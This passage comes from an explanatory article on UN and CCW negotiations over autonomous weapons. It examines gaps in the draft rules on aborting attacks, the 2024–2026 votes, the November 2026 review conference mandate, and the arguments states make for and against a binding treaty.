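The answers in the first column are defensible. Requiring someone to look at the radar that a Harpy attacks would add little, and such a rule would also apply to much ordinary artillery. It makes more sense to require that a person have information about who is in the area, however they get it.

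The abort rule in the UN draft has an important gap because a weapon could comply without anyone being able to recall it. The rule recommends that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them. Because of the "and/or", a drone that shuts itself down after an hour would comply even if nobody could recall it five minutes into its flight. The draft also says that states "should" take this measure, which is weaker than "must".

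The last column is empty partly because the diplomats were writing rules for weapons and left discipline to national military law, which gives troops little protection when they merely doubt a target. The draft includes provisions for a "responsible chain of command", training, understandable displays and steps to reduce automation bias. These could all help an operator recognise a mistake, but they would not reassure an operator who expects to lose their job for acting on it. Adding a sentence to protect people who halt an attack in good faith would be a small concession for governments.

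Rules for autonomous weapons also miss most cases in which software only recommends a target. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that the agenda in Geneva was "very narrow" for this reason. The law scholar Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, thinks the new definition could reach further than governments expect. It covers components "operating together", so a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one. The rules could then apply to some targeting software connected to an autonomous weapon, but not to software that only lists buildings for officers to approve one by one.

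### The votes and the Geneva conference

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution urging the Geneva experts to finish their text with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Israel were among the six countries that voted against it.

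On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the Geneva talks to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Such resolutions are not binding, and a vote for "an instrument" is not necessarily a vote for a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, and in November Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95.

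The treaty's supporters hoped for a negotiating mandate from the convention's review conference, held every five years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

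The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. Diplomats told Infocom that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work for two more years and recommend in 2028 whether the result should be legally binding.

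Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. The earlier mandate was only for a set of elements and the new one is for an instrument, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

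### For and against a treaty

One argument for a treaty is that governments should act before autonomous weapons become an established part of military practice, as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly argued in Human Rights Watch (2026). Austria warned that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. For example, two armies could both claim to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" even if only one requires an abort link. A treaty could also forbid particular weapons, such as those that target people, without a court first having to decide whether a given attack was indiscriminate.

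The opponents make different arguments. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form. It also said these weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

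Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient. It regards human judgment and control as possible ways to comply with the law, not as separate legal requirements. It wanted the text to focus on whether an attack is lawful and let armies decide how to ensure that. Turkey said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one.

The United States praised the September text and asked for more time. Its delegate wanted experts to work out in detail how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily share their practice. Løvold reports that both the United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

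India supported further talks but warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and noted that countries face different security threats. Singapore shares the long-term aim of binding rules but argues that a premature treaty would achieve little if the countries that build these weapons stayed out.

The most important of these objections, that existing law is enough, is partly right. An unlawful attack is unlawful whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the duty to cancel an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected, and this may never become apparent if the weapon sends no data back to its operators. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify targets, but the word "feasible" leaves them a great deal of discretion. An army that has bought drones without a return link can truthfully say that watching the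 target was not feasible. A treaty could require the link, or forbid using drones without one where civilians are likely to be.

Israel's preference for judging outcomes has a similar weakness. Under a rule about outcomes, investigators can establish that a strike was wrongful only after it has happened, if anyone investigates, whereas a rule about deactivation gives someone a chance to prevent it. However, a deactivation rule would sometimes prohibit a weapon that would have performed well, particularly where the enemy is jamming every radio link.

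Singapore's warning is harder to answer. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a strong protocol, and both could stay out of a treaty made elsewhere. Supporters often point to the 1997 landmine ban, which governments negotiated outside the convention. It made mines less acceptable even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave that treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Governments that feel equally threatened may be reluctant to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their links.
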